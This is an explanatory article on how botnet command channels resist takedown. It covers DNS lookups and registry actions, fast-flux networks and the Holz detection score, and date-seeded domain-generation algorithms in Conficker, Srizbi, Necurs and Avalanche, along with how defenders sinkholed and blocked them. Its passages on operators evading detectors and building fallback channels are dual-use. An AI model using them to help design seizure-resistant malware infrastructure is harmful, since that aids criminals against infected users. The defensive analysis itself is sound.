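# Malware command channels designed to resist seizure

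## How infected machines find their controllers, and where defenders can intervene

A botnet is a set of computers, phones, routers or other connected devices that are infected with malware and controlled remotely by one person or group, the operator. Each infected device is a bot. Operators use botnets to send spam, flood websites with traffic until they fail, steal data and route traffic through other people's internet connections. To do this, they need a command channel (often called "C2", for command and control) to send orders to the bots and get data back. Defenders have usually attacked this channel because cleaning hundreds of thousands of machines one by one is slow, and most owners do not know that anything is wrong. Operators have responded by moving the channel onto rapidly changing addresses, computed domain names, networks of bots that pass messages to one another, accounts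 on popular websites and, more recently, blockchains.

### Why malware looks up a name

The simplest design puts the command server's IP address directly into the malware. This is fragile because the hosting company that controls the address can disconnect the server. Every copy of the malware already in circulation then keeps trying to reach a server that is offline, and the operator cannot send a corrected address because the connection needed to deliver it is gone. The machines are still infected but are useless to the operator, which Randall, Hardaker and colleagues call the "sunk cost" problem in *The Challenges of Blockchain-Based Naming Systems for Malware Defenders* (2022).

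In *Unplugging PlugX*, Aimé and Meslay (2024) studied a variant of a worm (malware that copies itself from machine to machine) built on the spying tool PlugX. The variant spread on USB drives, and all its copies called one fixed address. By September 2023 nothing answered at that address. The researchers obtained it for $7, put their own server behind it, and were soon receiving about 1,000 requests a second. Six months later they were still seeing requests from 90,000 to 100,000 different source addresses a day, and had logged 2.5 million in all, from more than 170 countries.

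Most operators avoid stranding their bots like this by adding a naming layer, which the bot consults to learn its server's current address. The malware then contains only a name, and the operator can point that name at a new machine without updating the bots. Most botnets have used the Domain Name System (DNS) for this. DNS is the internet's ordinary directory, which turns a name such as example.com into an address. Every device supports it, it is easy to set up, and hardly any network blocks it.

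In 2008, networks cut off McColo, a hosting company that served mostly criminals. Spam fell by as much as two-thirds, then returned to its normal level as botnets moved to other hosts, according to *Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013). To recover, a botnet that found its servers through DNS needed only a new server and a changed DNS record.

### One lookup, from bot to server

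Suppose the malware contains the name example.com. The bot sends that name to a resolver, a server that looks up addresses for its clients. A DNS root server directs the resolver to the machines that handle names ending in .com. Those machines belong to the registry, the organisation that runs .com, and they direct the resolver to the name servers responsible for example.com. One of these name servers returns the address, and the bot connects to it. The operator at each step can interrupt the process, though how effective this is varies greatly.

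The resolver usually belongs to the bot's internet provider or, in an office, to the employer. Its owner can set it to refuse queries for names on a blocklist. Some providers also divert every DNS query on their network to their own resolver, so that the blocklist covers customers who chose a different one. But a blocklist protects only the people behind that resolver, and only until the botnet's operator registers another name. Bots can also use a different resolver. *Kimwolf Exposed*, a December 2025 analysis by the Chinese security laboratory XLab, reports that Kimwolf, a botnet made up mainly of Android TV boxes, sends encrypted queries to large public resolvers.

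At the registry, one change affects the whole internet. The registrar, the company that sold the name, takes no part in the lookup itself, but it tells the registry which name servers to list and can withdraw them. Most takedowns of domain names happen at one of these two places. ICANN, the body that contracts with both, set out the registry's options in a voluntary guide, ICANN's *Framework for Registry Operator to Respond to Security Threats*. Registries often begin by referring the case to the registrar, which has the contract with the customer. If that fails, or if the threat is too large for one registrar, the registry can act directly:

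| Action by the registry | What it does to the name | What happens to the bots |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Removes it from the list that the registry's servers answer from | They get no address; the registry can easily reverse this |
| Lock | Stops anyone transferring, deleting or editing it | They still get an address, so a lock usually accompanies some other measure |
| Redirect | Replaces its name servers | They go wherever the new name servers send them |
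| Transfer | Moves it to a registrar suited to managing it | Depends on what that registrar then does |
| Delete | Ends the registration | They get no address until somebody registers the name again |

Deleting a domain name is one of the weaker options, because the operator can buy it back. Placing the name on hold prevents this. Redirecting it helps defenders most, because they can send the bots to a sinkhole, a server they control that records which machines connect and keeps them away from the operator. Those records make it possible to warn the machines' owners.

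Since April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required registrars to act promptly once they have usable evidence that a domain is being used for a botnet or other listed abuse. Registries must at least refer such cases to the registrar or act themselves. Both can suspend a whole domain, such as example.com, but not a single page or subdomain. ICANN's *Compliance With DNS Abuse Obligations* gives the example of a car brand whose domain hosts company email and many franchisees' websites. An intruder has hijacked one of those sites, but suspending the domain would cut off everything on it, so the document recommends notifying the brand and setting a deadline.

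Registrars also need only examine the name reported to them. An operator with fifty names at one registrar can lose one and keep using the other forty-nine until somebody reports each of them. The *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026) from the GNSO, the ICANN body that makes policy for generic endings such as .com, proposes requiring a registrar with evidence against one name to check the names associated with it. The proposal was still open for comment in August 2026, and it would not require checks across different registrars.

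A court can compel a registrar or registry that will not act on request, provided the company is within the court's jurisdiction. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's *Improving the Workflow of Fighting Botnets* notes that some registries want a court order even where the law does not require one, particularly before they sinkhole a name. A court-ordered seizure normally combines two actions from the table, with the registry redirecting the name and freezing it so that the operator cannot change it back. This protection depends on the honesty of the people who administer the name. After defenders had taken the domains of Mariposa, a botnet of some 600,000 machines, its operators bribed a registrar to return them.

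Further down the chain, the name server holds the record that gives the controller's address. It may belong to the registrar, a specialist company or the malware's operator. Whoever runs it can change or remove the record, and police can seize the machine. Defenders seldom need either step, because once the registry lists different name servers, lookups no longer reach the old one.

The remaining target is the command server, which its hosting company can disconnect or hand over to the police. The carriers that move traffic across the internet can also null-route the server's address, discarding everything sent there. Researchers have null-routed more than 550 command servers of Kimwolf and a related botnet, Aisuru, according to OffSeq's *Researchers Null-Route Over 550 Kimwolf and Aisuru Botnet Command Servers*. This doesn't require help from the registrar or the host, but it collects no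 information about the bots. It also leaves the name untouched, so an operator who still controls the name can rent another server and continue.

### What the operator must decide in advance

An operator must give bots a way to regain contact before their server is lost, either by building it into the malware or by sending it while the server still works, because the operator cannot send anything once all contact is gone. The operator might include spare domain names, a procedure that computes new ones, the addresses of other bots, or the location of a web page to check.

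Defenders can exploit a botnet's fallback, since they can obtain a copy of the malware and study it before the bots need the fallback. Late in 2025, XLab took control of one of the command domains in a recent version of Kimwolf. On December 3, about 1.36 million addresses contacted it. The next day, unidentified parties disabled some of Kimwolf's other domains. The bots that had relied on those switched to the remaining domains, including XLab's, and the count at XLab's server rose to 1.83 million.

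The operators replaced all the command addresses in their malware, and XLab's daily count fell to around 200,000. Presumably they could still reach many of the devices, through a surviving server or by infecting them again. Because a partial takedown leaves that possibility open, defenders try to find every name and every fallback before disabling them together.

Nadji and colleagues built a system that starts from a botnet's known domains and searches historical DNS records for others that pointed to the same machines. It also runs samples of the malware under conditions that imitate the loss of the main servers, and records what they try next. Some samples retry the same built-in names, while others switch to computed names or to a network of other bots. In 2013, the researchers judged that defenders could probably disable 42 of 45 active botnets through DNS alone. This was a forecast,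 not a count of completed takedowns, but it suggests that few operators then had a working fallback outside the DNS.

### Why capturing the address may not give control

A defender who runs a sinkhole receives the connections that bots make to check for commands, and can immediately use them to make a rough count of the bots. Home internet providers reassign addresses, so the count may include one TV box several times. It also misses boxes that are switched off or that connect to a server the defender doesn't control. After weighing these errors against each other, XLab estimated that Kimwolf had more than 1.8 million devices.

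Defenders who take over a controller's domain still can't order the bots to delete the malware if the operator uses signed commands, as careful operators do. The operator signs with a private key, and the malware contains a mathematically linked public key that can check signatures but not produce them. A defender who takes the malware apart therefore finds only the public key, which can't be used to issue orders. Kimwolf checks the signature when a connection opens, and the bot accepts instructions only after verifying a signed message from the server. XLab held the domain but not the private key, so its sinkhole server could receive connections from the bots but could not pass that check. Machines cut off from the operator this way are still infected, and they stay isolated only as long as somebody keeps the sinkhole running. If defenders obtained the private key, say from a captured server,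 they could sign orders themselves.

The PlugX worm did not check that commands came from its operator. Its messages were encrypted, but the encryption did not depend on a secret that only the operator held, so anyone who controlled the address the bots contacted could command them. Aimé and Meslay, who acquired that address for $7, concluded that an abandoned botnet is still dangerous because another criminal could have done the same. They found that the worm could be made to remove itself, and proposed that national authorities decide whether to do this. In the United States, the Justice Department obtained nine court warrants, beginning in August 2024, under which the FBI used the method to delete PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks.

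### Two kinds of resistance to takedown

Operators choose the naming layer carefully because so much depends on it. Randall and colleagues say that an ideal one would make individual names hard for anyone to remove and would be disruptive to block or shut down as a whole. Whether a name can be removed depends on whether some central authority has the power to do it. How disruptive blocking would be depends mostly on legitimate users, because a defender who blocks a service that millions of people need does more harm than the botnet, or at least faces many complaints.

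DNS does very well on the second criterion because no business or internet provider could block it and still offer a usable connection. However, registrars and registries can use all the powers described above against individual names. Some malware computes long lists of possible names, which makes losing any one of them matter less but doesn't remove those powers.

An operator can put a server's address in a public social media post. The bots' visits look like anyone else's, and blocking the whole site is impractical for most networks. But the company that runs the site can delete the post, generally wants to, and sometimes has a legal duty to do so.

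Malware can reach its controllers through Tor, a volunteer-run network that relays traffic through several machines to conceal its source and destination. Hidden servers on Tor have names that registrars don't sell and can't withdraw. But Tor traffic is easy to recognise and comparatively few people use it, so some defenders block all of it and accept the small disruption to legitimate users.

Randall and colleagues say only that a trade-off exists "to some extent", which is reasonable because it isn't inevitable. Most services large enough to be painful to block have had a company or registry that could remove a single entry, while most systems with nobody in charge have stayed small. An operator would benefit greatly from a system that was both popular and without an owner. As far as Randall and colleagues know, cryptocurrencies and their blockchains were the first strongly censorship-resistant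 systems to attract a substantial community of legitimate users.

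## Fast-flux DNS

Defenders can disconnect a command server or null-route its address only if they know the address. Fast flux hides that address. The domain name in the malware stays the same, but the addresses it resolves to change every few minutes, and all of them belong to infected machines that relay traffic to the real server. The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, described the technique in 2007. That July, Dark Reading's *Attackers Hide in Fast Flux* (2007) reported that the criminals behind two malware families, Storm and Warezov, had already moved to it.

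### Single flux

Fast flux uses two ordinary features of DNS. The answer to a lookup can list several addresses, which lets large websites spread visitors over several servers. The answer also carries a time to live, the number of seconds a resolver may reuse it before asking again. Technical guidance from 1996 recommended a minimum of one to five days, but fast-flux domains usually set it to a few minutes.

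The operator installs a relay program on some of the bots, and the domain's name server answers each lookup with a handful of their addresses. To get orders, a bot looks up the name and connects to one of these addresses. The machine there, often a home computer whose owner doesn't know it is infected, forwards the request to the hidden server (researchers call it the "mothership") and passes back the reply. Once the DNS record's time to live runs out, the next lookup returns the addresses of other machines.

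Criminals use the same arrangement for scam websites, with a victim's browser in place of the bot. Much of the evidence about fast flux comes from these sites, because researchers can collect their domains from spam. Holz, Gorecki and colleagues (2008), in *Measuring and Detecting Fast-Flux Service Networks*, looked up a domain from a spam email and received five addresses, all on home connections, in the United States, Germany and Portugal. Ten minutes later, a second lookup returned five different addresses.

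Getting one relay disconnected achieves very little. At any moment the DNS record lists only a small fraction of the botnet, according to CircleID (2008), so the operator has plenty of replacements. Blocking addresses also achieves little, since the domain has usually moved to other addresses before the block takes effect.

The server's location can still be discovered. Holz and colleagues pointed out that an internet provider with a relay on its network can see traffic both entering and leaving that machine. The provider could find the mothership by sending a request through the relay and watching where it goes next. There are probably few motherships. When the researchers probed 300 relays, the servers behind them returned only three software banners, and one banner accounted for 275 of the replies. They warned against reading too much into this, because banners do not reliably identify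 a server.

### Double flux

Single flux leaves the name server at a fixed address, where defenders can find it and have it shut down. *Fast Flux 101*, by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, uses a fictional case to show how operators respond. An investigator who cannot keep up with a phishing site's relays goes after its name server instead, so the criminal puts the name server behind infected machines too.

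In a double-flux arrangement, the registry's servers direct the resolver to an infected machine, which relays the DNS query to the operator's hidden server and returns the answer. That answer contains the address of another infected machine, which relays the connection to the operator's equipment.

The domain name is still vulnerable because the registry can redirect it away from the relays, however many there are. Holz and colleagues recommended in 2008 that defenders compile lists of fast-flux domains automatically and send them to registrars, and the police operation that dismantled the fast-flux network Avalanche in 2016 relied heavily on taking control of domains. However, defenders have difficulty keeping pace with new domains. In Unit 42's fictional scenario, the investigator gets the phishing domain removed, but the criminal buys cheap new ones faster than the investigator's team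 can have them taken down.

### A score for recognising fast flux

Someone has to notice that a domain is using fast flux before anyone can ask a registrar to act. Holz and colleagues looked for signs that an operator would find hard to avoid. A company can choose where to put its servers, but a botnet operator has to use whatever machines the malware has infected, and these are scattered across many internet providers. Their owners also switch them off without warning, so the operator has to list several in DNS at once.

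The researchers tried three inputs: the number of different addresses that a domain returned over two lookups, the number of different networks that those addresses belonged to, and the number of name servers in one lookup. A "network" here means an autonomous system, a set of addresses under one organisation's management, such as an internet provider's. They then took 128 domains that they had confirmed by hand as fast flux and 5,803 legitimate ones, and computed the weights that separated the two groups by the widest margin. The name servers received a weight of zero, which leaves:

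score = (1.32 × addresses) + (18.54 × networks)

A score above 142.38 indicates fast flux. One extra network counts for as much as 14 extra addresses, so a big website with many servers in one place scores low. The paper's own examples show how this works:

| Domain | Addresses | Networks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| myspace.com, then among the ten busiest websites | 3 | 1 | 3.96 + 18.54 = 22.50 |
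| Spam domain, first lookup only | 5 | 4 | 6.60 + 74.16 = 80.76 |
| Spam domain, both lookups, if they cover seven networks | 10 | 7 | 13.20 + 129.78 = 142.98 |

A repeat lookup of myspace.com returned the same three addresses, so its score did not change. The spam domain's score is below the threshold after one lookup, although a person would immediately be suspicious of five home connections in three countries. The second lookup brings the total to ten addresses, and the score passes the threshold if the new addresses add at least three networks. Holz and colleagues list the networks only for the first lookup, so the last row shows the minimum score that would trigger an alarm, which may not be the domain's actual score.

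The researchers repeatedly computed the weights from nine tenths of their domains and tested the score on the remaining tenth. The score was right 99.98% of the time. Labelling every domain legitimate would have been right about 98% of the time, because only about 2% of the sample was fast flux, but the score made only about one mistake in 5,931 domains. The researchers then applied it to 7,389 domains from spam sent in August 2007 and identified 29.7% as fast flux. An earlier study of spam from November 2006 had reported none.

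### Why content delivery networks cause false alarms

A content delivery network (CDN) is a commercial service that keeps copies of a website on servers around the world and directs each visitor to a nearby or lightly loaded one. Like a fast-flux domain, it returns changing sets of addresses with a short time to live, and for much the same reason, since any one machine may fail or become overloaded. Holz and colleagues therefore left the time to live out of their formula and used it only to discard domains whose records lasted 30 minutes or more. They relied on the number of networks to tell the two apart, because they had found that a CDN's answers tended to come from a single network.

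That is not always true, because some CDNs place servers inside many internet providers' networks. In 2025, the DNS data company DomainTools ran the 2008 formula, with its original weights, on a live feed of DNS changes. Its *Finding Fast Flux Fully Qualified Domain Names* lists some of the names that exceeded the threshold on a single lookup. One contains "cdn" and returned ten addresses in seven networks. It scores 142.98, the minimum at which the 2007 spam domain would have set off an alarm.

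Another hit returned 21 addresses in 21 networks and scored 417.06. DomainTools thought from the domain's name that it was probably a cryptocurrency "seeder", which gives newcomers the addresses of other participants. Those participants run their own machines on home and rented connections all over the world, so the formula cannot distinguish them from bots. DomainTools did not determine whether any of its hits were malicious, and its program had already skipped names belonging to Akamai, Google, Netflix and other large services. The score is better for choosing domains to investigate than for deciding which ones to block.

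### How quickly the addresses change

Holz and colleagues looked up 33 fast-flux domains every five minutes for seven weeks in the summer of 2007 and counted 18,214 addresses in 818 networks. A single domain from which Storm distributed copies of its malware used more than 50,000 addresses in four weeks.

For *Good Guys vs. Bot Guise*, Knysz, Hu and Shin monitored fast-flux domains from 312 machines around the world for over four months in 2010. A typical domain went through thousands of addresses in that time, and the busiest used more than 35,000. Fewer than one in ten of the machines at those addresses stayed reachable continuously for a day. The operators therefore had to keep replacing addresses to keep the service running, even if nobody was trying to block them.

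In measurements from 2007, more than 4% of lookups of fast-flux domains failed, compared with about 0.01% for popular legitimate sites. This matters less for a command channel than for an online shop, because a bot can try again later.

More recent counts show smaller address pools. Unit 42's detector found 2,679 fast-flux domains between December 2020 and January 2021. They included command domains for Smoke Loader, which installs other malware on infected machines. Those command domains used nearly 100 addresses in less than two weeks. The earlier and more recent counts come from different detectors watching different domains, so they don't establish that fast-flux networks have shrunk.

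### Operators who imitated legitimate networks

Holz and colleagues expected operators to start imitating CDNs, and advised defenders to adjust the score's weights periodically. The original weights had been almost perfect on the botnets of 2007, but by 2010 they had largely stopped working. Knysz and colleagues tested them on a small sample of 45 fast-flux domains verified by hand, and the score caught six, missing 87%. A rival detector, which also looked for words such as "dialup" in the names that internet providers give to customers' connections, caught 12.

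Some of the domains had become much less conspicuous. One returned five addresses at a time and replaced only one or two about every 17 minutes, so two successive lookups gave results much like those for an ordinary website. Adjusting the threshold to catch such domains would also flag more legitimate sites.

Monitoring a domain for longer helps, because a fast-flux domain must keep adding new machines as the old ones go offline, while an ordinary site returns to the same servers. CDNs also complicate this test. In 2010, many of the monitoring machines recorded more than 400 addresses in a week for myspace.com, which had been the example of an ordinary site three years earlier. A limit high enough to avoid flagging it would let a botnet use many addresses undetected, and a scam might be over by the end of the week. Knysz and colleagues were exploring a method that compares DNS answers from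 many parts of the world, because they thought a botnet would find a CDN's geographical pattern harder to copy.

Later detectors aimed to work from less data or with fewer mistakes. *Fast Flux Service Network Detection via Data Mining on Passive DNS Traffic* (Lombardo, Saeli and colleagues, 2018) combined several measures of a company's DNS traffic and tested them for a month. The system found every fast-flux domain with very few false alarms. However, the researchers had inserted recordings of known malware into the traffic, so the test could not show how operators would respond to the detector. *PASSVM* (2020) describes a system meant to classify a domain from a single DNS response, so that a resolver could block it on the first lookup. It cites renewed use of fast flux by major botnets such as SandiFlux and DarkCloud.

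### The 2025 advisory and what came after

On April 3, 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and five partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand jointly warned that many networks had no defence against fast flux. Their advisory, *Fast Flux* (2025), links the technique to attacks with Hive and Nefilim, two kinds of ransomware (malware that locks a victim's data and demands payment), and to Gamaredon, a Russian hacking group that uses it to make address blocking less effective. The advisory cites security companies' reports from 2021 to 2024 for these cases, but gives no figure for how common fast flux is.

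According to the advisory, "bulletproof" hosting companies, which ignore complaints and evade police requests, also sell fast flux to customers who have no botnet of their own. One advertised that customers could switch it on from a control panel. Complaints and blocklist entries would then target the relays, leaving the customer's real server "clean".

The agencies mainly ask providers of protective DNS (resolvers that refuse to answer for dangerous domains) to develop reliable ways of detecting fast flux, block the domains or redirect them to a sinkhole, and share what they find. Suggested signs of fast flux include addresses that change every three to five minutes and addresses in inconsistent locations. The advisory warns providers to exempt known CDNs, and tells customers to ask whether their provider offers this protection, because some don't.

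Infoblox, a large protective DNS company, replied that fast flux was rare and that blocking the domain defeats it, even if the IP addresses keep changing. It later argued that attackers had largely abandoned the technique because it takes a lot of skill and resources to run and gives little advantage. Infoblox was defending a product that customers had begun to question, but the DomainTools analysis was written by someone who had worked on fast flux for ICANN in 2008 and had also thought that it had mostly faded. Criminals had turned to free reverse proxies, commercial services that stand in front of a website and conceal its server.

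Good evidence supports that shift. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) found 587,784 attack domains on the network of Cloudflare, which provides such a service. Two addresses each served more than 230,000 of them. A reverse proxy hides the server without a botnet, but the operator then depends on a company that can close the account.

However, renting a fast-flux service removes much of the difficulty that Infoblox described. Researchers at the security company Silent Push bought a subscription and studied how the service behaved so they could search for other customers. *Silent Push Tracks a Mass Phishing Operation Through Fast Flux* (Kelly, 2026) reports that a single search found thousands of live phishing domains, including those of a large campaign against customers of Canadian banks. Because these were scam sites, the finding does not show how many botnets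 receive commands through fast flux. Kelly agrees with Infoblox that blocking the domain works, but adds that it is slow and that defenders have to know every domain the operation uses.

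## Domain-generation algorithms seeded by the date

Fast flux still leaves defenders a fixed domain name to block, so operators made the name temporary as well. A domain-generation algorithm (DGA) is a procedure built into the malware that turns an input called the seed into a list of domain names. The operator runs the same procedure and gets the same list, so the bots and the operator can use the same domain without first exchanging a message. If the seed is the date, the list changes every day, and the bots may have moved on to other names by the time defenders block one.

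### How bots and operator compute the same list

Conficker, a worm that began spreading between Windows computers in November 2008, is among the best-documented examples. Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran analyzed its first two versions, A and B, in *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*. A computer infected with version A gets the date from one of six popular websites, presumably because its own clock may be wrong. It then feeds the date into a pseudorandom number generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same starting value. Conficker converts that sequence into 250 strings of letters and adds an ending such as .com or .org to each. Every copy of version A therefore generates the same 250 domain names on the same day.

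The bot tries these names in random order. Most don't exist, so the lookup fails and the bot goes on to the next. When a name leads to a server, the bot requests a file to run. Version A goes through the list every three hours and version B every two. B uses different constants in the calculation, so its 250 names don't overlap with A's.

The operator needs only one name from each list. They can work out the list for a day next month, register one of the names for a few dollars, and have a server ready when the bots start looking for it. A defender who wants to cut the bots off from the operator has to control all 250 names on the list, and a new 250 each day.

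Defenders who take the malware apart obtain the procedure for generating domain names, and because the date is predictable, they can list the names for any future day. They can then register names before the operator does and point them at a sinkhole. Conficker's author had prepared for this by making the bots accept only signed commands, so defenders who held a name could count the bots but not give them orders.

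### Srizbi and the cost of buying every name

The spam botnet Srizbi had already shown that a DGA could reconnect bots after a takedown. *The Rise and Fall of Reactor Mailer* cites an estimate that, at its peak, Srizbi's bots sent 60% of the world's spam. Its command servers were at the hosting company McColo. Networks disconnected McColo on November 11, 2008, according to *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet* (Mori, Esquivel and colleagues, 2009). The following week, the security company FireEye could see more than 450,000 bots from various botnets trying to reach servers that had gone offline, according to *Botnets Still Fighting McColo Hangover* (Hines, 2008).

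Srizbi's bots used a DGA as a fallback when they could not reach McColo, trying computed domain names that changed every three days. FireEye had worked out the algorithm and was registering the names before the operators could. Keizer (2008) reports in *Massive botnet returns from the dead, starts spamming* that the company bought a couple of hundred before deciding it could not afford to continue. The operators registered the five names in the next cycle. On November 25, two weeks after the shutdown, bots connected to new servers in Estonia, which updated their malware and sent them instructions to spam Russian speakers.

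The DGA restored the operators' contact with part of the Srizbi botnet, but apparently not for long enough to rebuild it. According to The Register's *Srizbi spam botnet in failed resurrection* (2008), about 100,000 of some 500,000 infected machines were able to connect for about 13 hours before the Estonian servers went offline, though one server in Germany was still running. Months later, the security company Sophos wrote that Srizbi had still not recovered and that security companies had been interfering with its domain names.

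Srizbi's operators needed only five domain names that nobody else had bought to regain control of their bots. Rustock, another spam botnet with servers at McColo, depended on McColo coming back online because most of its bots contained fixed McColo addresses. A Swedish internet provider briefly reconnected McColo, and Rustock's operators used that time to redirect some of the bots to a server in Russia.

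FireEye's Fengmin Gong told Keizer that registering the names "was just a way to buy us time" to clean the infected machines. The company had been paying for each name itself, and there was no date when it could safely stop.

### Conficker and the help of the registries

Conficker presented the same problem on a larger scale. Piscitello's *Conficker Summary and Review* (2010) reports that Support Intelligence, a security company, was registering 500 domain names a day, 250 for each of the first two versions, and initially paid for them itself. CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and the Industry Response* (2009), which reprints Microsoft's account, puts the cost at thousands of dollars a day for the foreseeable future.

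In early 2009, the companies involved found a cheaper method. ICANN waived its fees, and the registries agreed to register or block the names themselves. The participants became known as the Conficker Working Group. When they announced the effort on February 12, they held every Conficker name for the next ten days. The antivirus company Kaspersky Lab also computed a year's worth of names for OpenDNS, a large public resolver, which directed them to the group's sinkholes. This protected OpenDNS users even from names the operator had registered.

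The operator adapted within weeks. In early March, researchers identified a version programmed to generate 50,000 names a day from April 1, under 110 endings. Most researchers call it Conficker C, though Microsoft calls it D. It had the longest list of names of any version, though it was not the last. Over a year, it would produce 18.25 million names, compared with 91,250 for either of the earlier versions. Many of the endings belonged to individual countries, whose registries had their own rules and had never dealt with the group before.

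### What the longer list gained and cost the operator

Each Conficker C bot tried only 500 of the 50,000 names a day, picking its own set at random, according to Symantec's *W32.Downadup.C Pseudo-Random Domain Name Generation* (2009), which uses another name for the worm. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, gives the same numbers. This scheme made the list much harder to block, but it also meant that most bots would miss any single name the operator registered.

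Suppose a day's list has n names, each bot tries k of them, and the operator has registered m. The number of different sets a bot could pick is C(n,k), the number of ways to choose k things from n. To miss the operator completely, a bot must pick all its names from the n − m that the operator does not hold, which it can do in C(n−m,k) ways. The chance that it finds at least one of the operator's names is therefore:

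P = 1 − C(n−m,k) / C(n,k)

When this chance is small, it is close to mk/n. With one registered name, it is exactly k/n. The figures below use k/n and apply to bots that are online and complete their search.

| | Conficker A or B | Conficker C |
|---|---|---|
| Names on the daily list (n) | 250 | 50,000 |
| Names each bot tries (k) | 250 | 500 |
| Bots that one registered name reaches in a day | 100% | 1% |
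| Names to block in a year | 91,250 | 18,250,000 |

An operator who registered one Conficker C name every day would reach about 26% of the bots in a month, because the chance that a bot misses the name on all 30 days is 0.99^30, or about 74%. Symantec estimated that the operator would reach a third. Adding 1% a day gives 30%, but that counts some bots more than once.

A single name missed by defenders could give the operator every bot running an earlier version, but only 1% of those running Conficker C. However, Conficker C gave defenders 200 times as many names to block. By the same formula, if they blocked all but 69 of a day's 50,000 names, or more than 99.8% of the list, an operator who registered those 69 could still reach half the bots that day.

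Reaching fewer bots at a time may have suited the operator. Symantec suggested that millions of machines contacting one server could overwhelm it. Symantec also pointed out that reaching 1% of the bots could be enough at first if those bots then passed the file to others, as Conficker C's bots could.

### Blocking 50,000 names a day

ICANN had less than four weeks to contact the registries for all 110 endings. Some registries would not block names without a court order. Piscitello notes that when malware produces a new list every day, waiting even one day for a court order can hinder the response. Sources disagree about how complete the coverage was by April 1. Microsoft's account says ICANN had secured the cooperation of all 110, while the Rendon Group found that the "vast majority" of country registries cooperated and that a few thought blocking the names would break their national rules.

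According to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009), the group then sent the registries a monthly list of names for several months ahead. An automated system checked that each name was blocked before its date and alerted the group if it wasn't.

The most important failures happened before April 1, on the much shorter lists. On March 10 and 17, defenders mistakenly left two names unregistered, and more machines upgraded to Conficker C. Nearly a million upgraded in total, according to the Rendon Group. Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009) write in *Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation* that these upgrades came through a few version B names and that, as far as they knew, defenders had kept every version A machine from upgrading.

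Blocking domain names could no longer isolate a machine once it had upgraded to Conficker C. The bots could now find one another and exchange files directly, and they used the DGA only as a backup, if that part of the program failed to start or had no file to share. In April, the operator used the direct connections to distribute new software, and defenders had no equivalent way to stop it. Some members of the group suspected that the 50,000 names were a distraction meant to use up their time, but nobody has established the operator's motive.

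Most infected machines never upgraded, and the blocking protected them. Almost everyone the Rendon Group interviewed said the effort had kept the operator from taking control of the botnet. They considered the failure to clean the machines its biggest shortcoming. A year after the worm appeared, about six million addresses still showed signs of version A or B, so defenders had to keep blocking domain names.

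Piscitello concluded that blocking names at the registries does not scale, because the malware's author can lengthen the list and spread it over more top-level domains with almost no effort. But the defenders' costs depend heavily on how they block the names, and later takedowns covered very long lists.

### Necurs in 2020

In March 2020, Microsoft, the security company Bitsight and the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation acted against Necurs, a botnet that criminals had used to send spam and deliver other malware, including ransomware. Shadowserver runs sinkholes and notifies the owners of infected networks. Researchers had worked out Necurs's DGAs and their seeds. Shadowserver's *Has the Sun Set on the Necurs Botnet* reports that they computed the 6.1 million names, under 42 endings, that the botnet would generate over 25 months. That is about 2.9 million a year, roughly a sixth of Conficker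 C's annual total.

Before the operation, Microsoft obtained an order from a federal court in New York on March 5, according to its *New action to disrupt world’s largest online criminal network*. The order required five US registries to seize the domain names that the operators already held and block the unregistered ones. Another 22 registries, which run country-code domains, agreed to act voluntarily.

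A registry can refuse to sell a name, so the partners did not have to buy all 6.1 million. They registered only about 1,000 a year, chosen so that every bot would find at least one sinkhole every day. In the first few days, the sinkholes recorded about 155,000 infected addresses a day.

Necurs had peaked in 2016 and 2017, by Bitsight's counts, and was already shrinking before the action. The precomputed list covered only the period to spring 2022. After that, any machine still infected would start trying names that nobody had blocked, unless defenders extended the list. Necurs also generated about 86,000 names ending in .bit, which no registry can withdraw because they are recorded on a blockchain.

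### When a computed name belongs to someone else

A long list of computed domain names will include some that legitimate owners have already registered. Conficker's bots could suddenly send a great deal of traffic to such a site, so the Working Group warned the owners in advance. In a takedown, police risk seizing a domain from somebody who has nothing to do with the malware.

Avalanche, the criminal hosting service that used fast flux, supported 21 malware families and about a million infected machines when police dismantled it in November 2016. *A Practical Approach for Taking Down Avalanche Botnets Under Real-World Constraints* (Le Pochat, Van hamme et al., 2020) reports that none of Avalanche's DGAs used an unpredictable seed, such as a future exchange rate, so investigators could list every domain name in advance. They computed about 850,000 names for each of the first three years. In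 2019 they looked five years ahead, which added almost two million names and brought the total to more than 4.3 million.

They repeated the work because many machines were still infected. In January 2020, more than three years after the arrests, machines at over two million addresses were still trying to contact the network.

Most of the computed names did not exist, and registries could block them without harming anyone. Fewer than one in 200 already had an owner, but that still left thousands to examine:

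| Takedown round | Names with an owner | Already in a researcher's sinkhole | Legitimate | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3,719 | 1,177 | 1,397 | 1,145 |
| 2018 | 2,010 | 594 | 1,014 | 402 |
| 2019 | 8,291 | 2,293 | 4,945 | 1,053 |

Apart from the sinkholes, most of the domain owners in every round were innocent. Some of Avalanche's malware generated short names, which can easily match real words or abbreviations, and some joined ordinary words together. The totals also include a few legitimate names written directly into the malware, such as the car rental company Sixt's. One malware family contacted such names but secretly redirected them on the infected computer so that its traffic would get past filters.

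Prosecutors at first sorted the names by hand. They could not wait to see whether a domain did anything malicious, because they aimed to act before the bots contacted it. They also avoided visiting the websites in case this alerted the operators. They could not look for bulk purchases, a common sign of spam domains, because an operator using a DGA buys few names. Of the malicious names from 2017 and 2018, 93.5% came from batches of fewer than ten at one registrar in a day.

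Le Pochat and colleagues trained a classifier on 36 measurements of each domain, such as its age, how long its owner had paid for it and how often people looked it up. Age and length of registration mattered most. Legitimate owners tend to keep a name for years, while operators tend to buy one shortly before the bots will look for it. An operator could imitate a legitimate owner's pattern only by planning further ahead and paying for longer.

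The classifier trained on the 2017 names correctly classified 84.3% of the 2018 names. That was too many mistakes for a decision that could take someone's website away, so the researchers had people label a random 15% of the new names for additional training and then check the names the classifier was least certain about. The combined process was 97.6% accurate and reduced the manual work by 66.2%. The reduction rose to 76.9% in 2019, when the classifier had two earlier years to learn from, which would leave about 1,400 of the 5,998 names for manual review.

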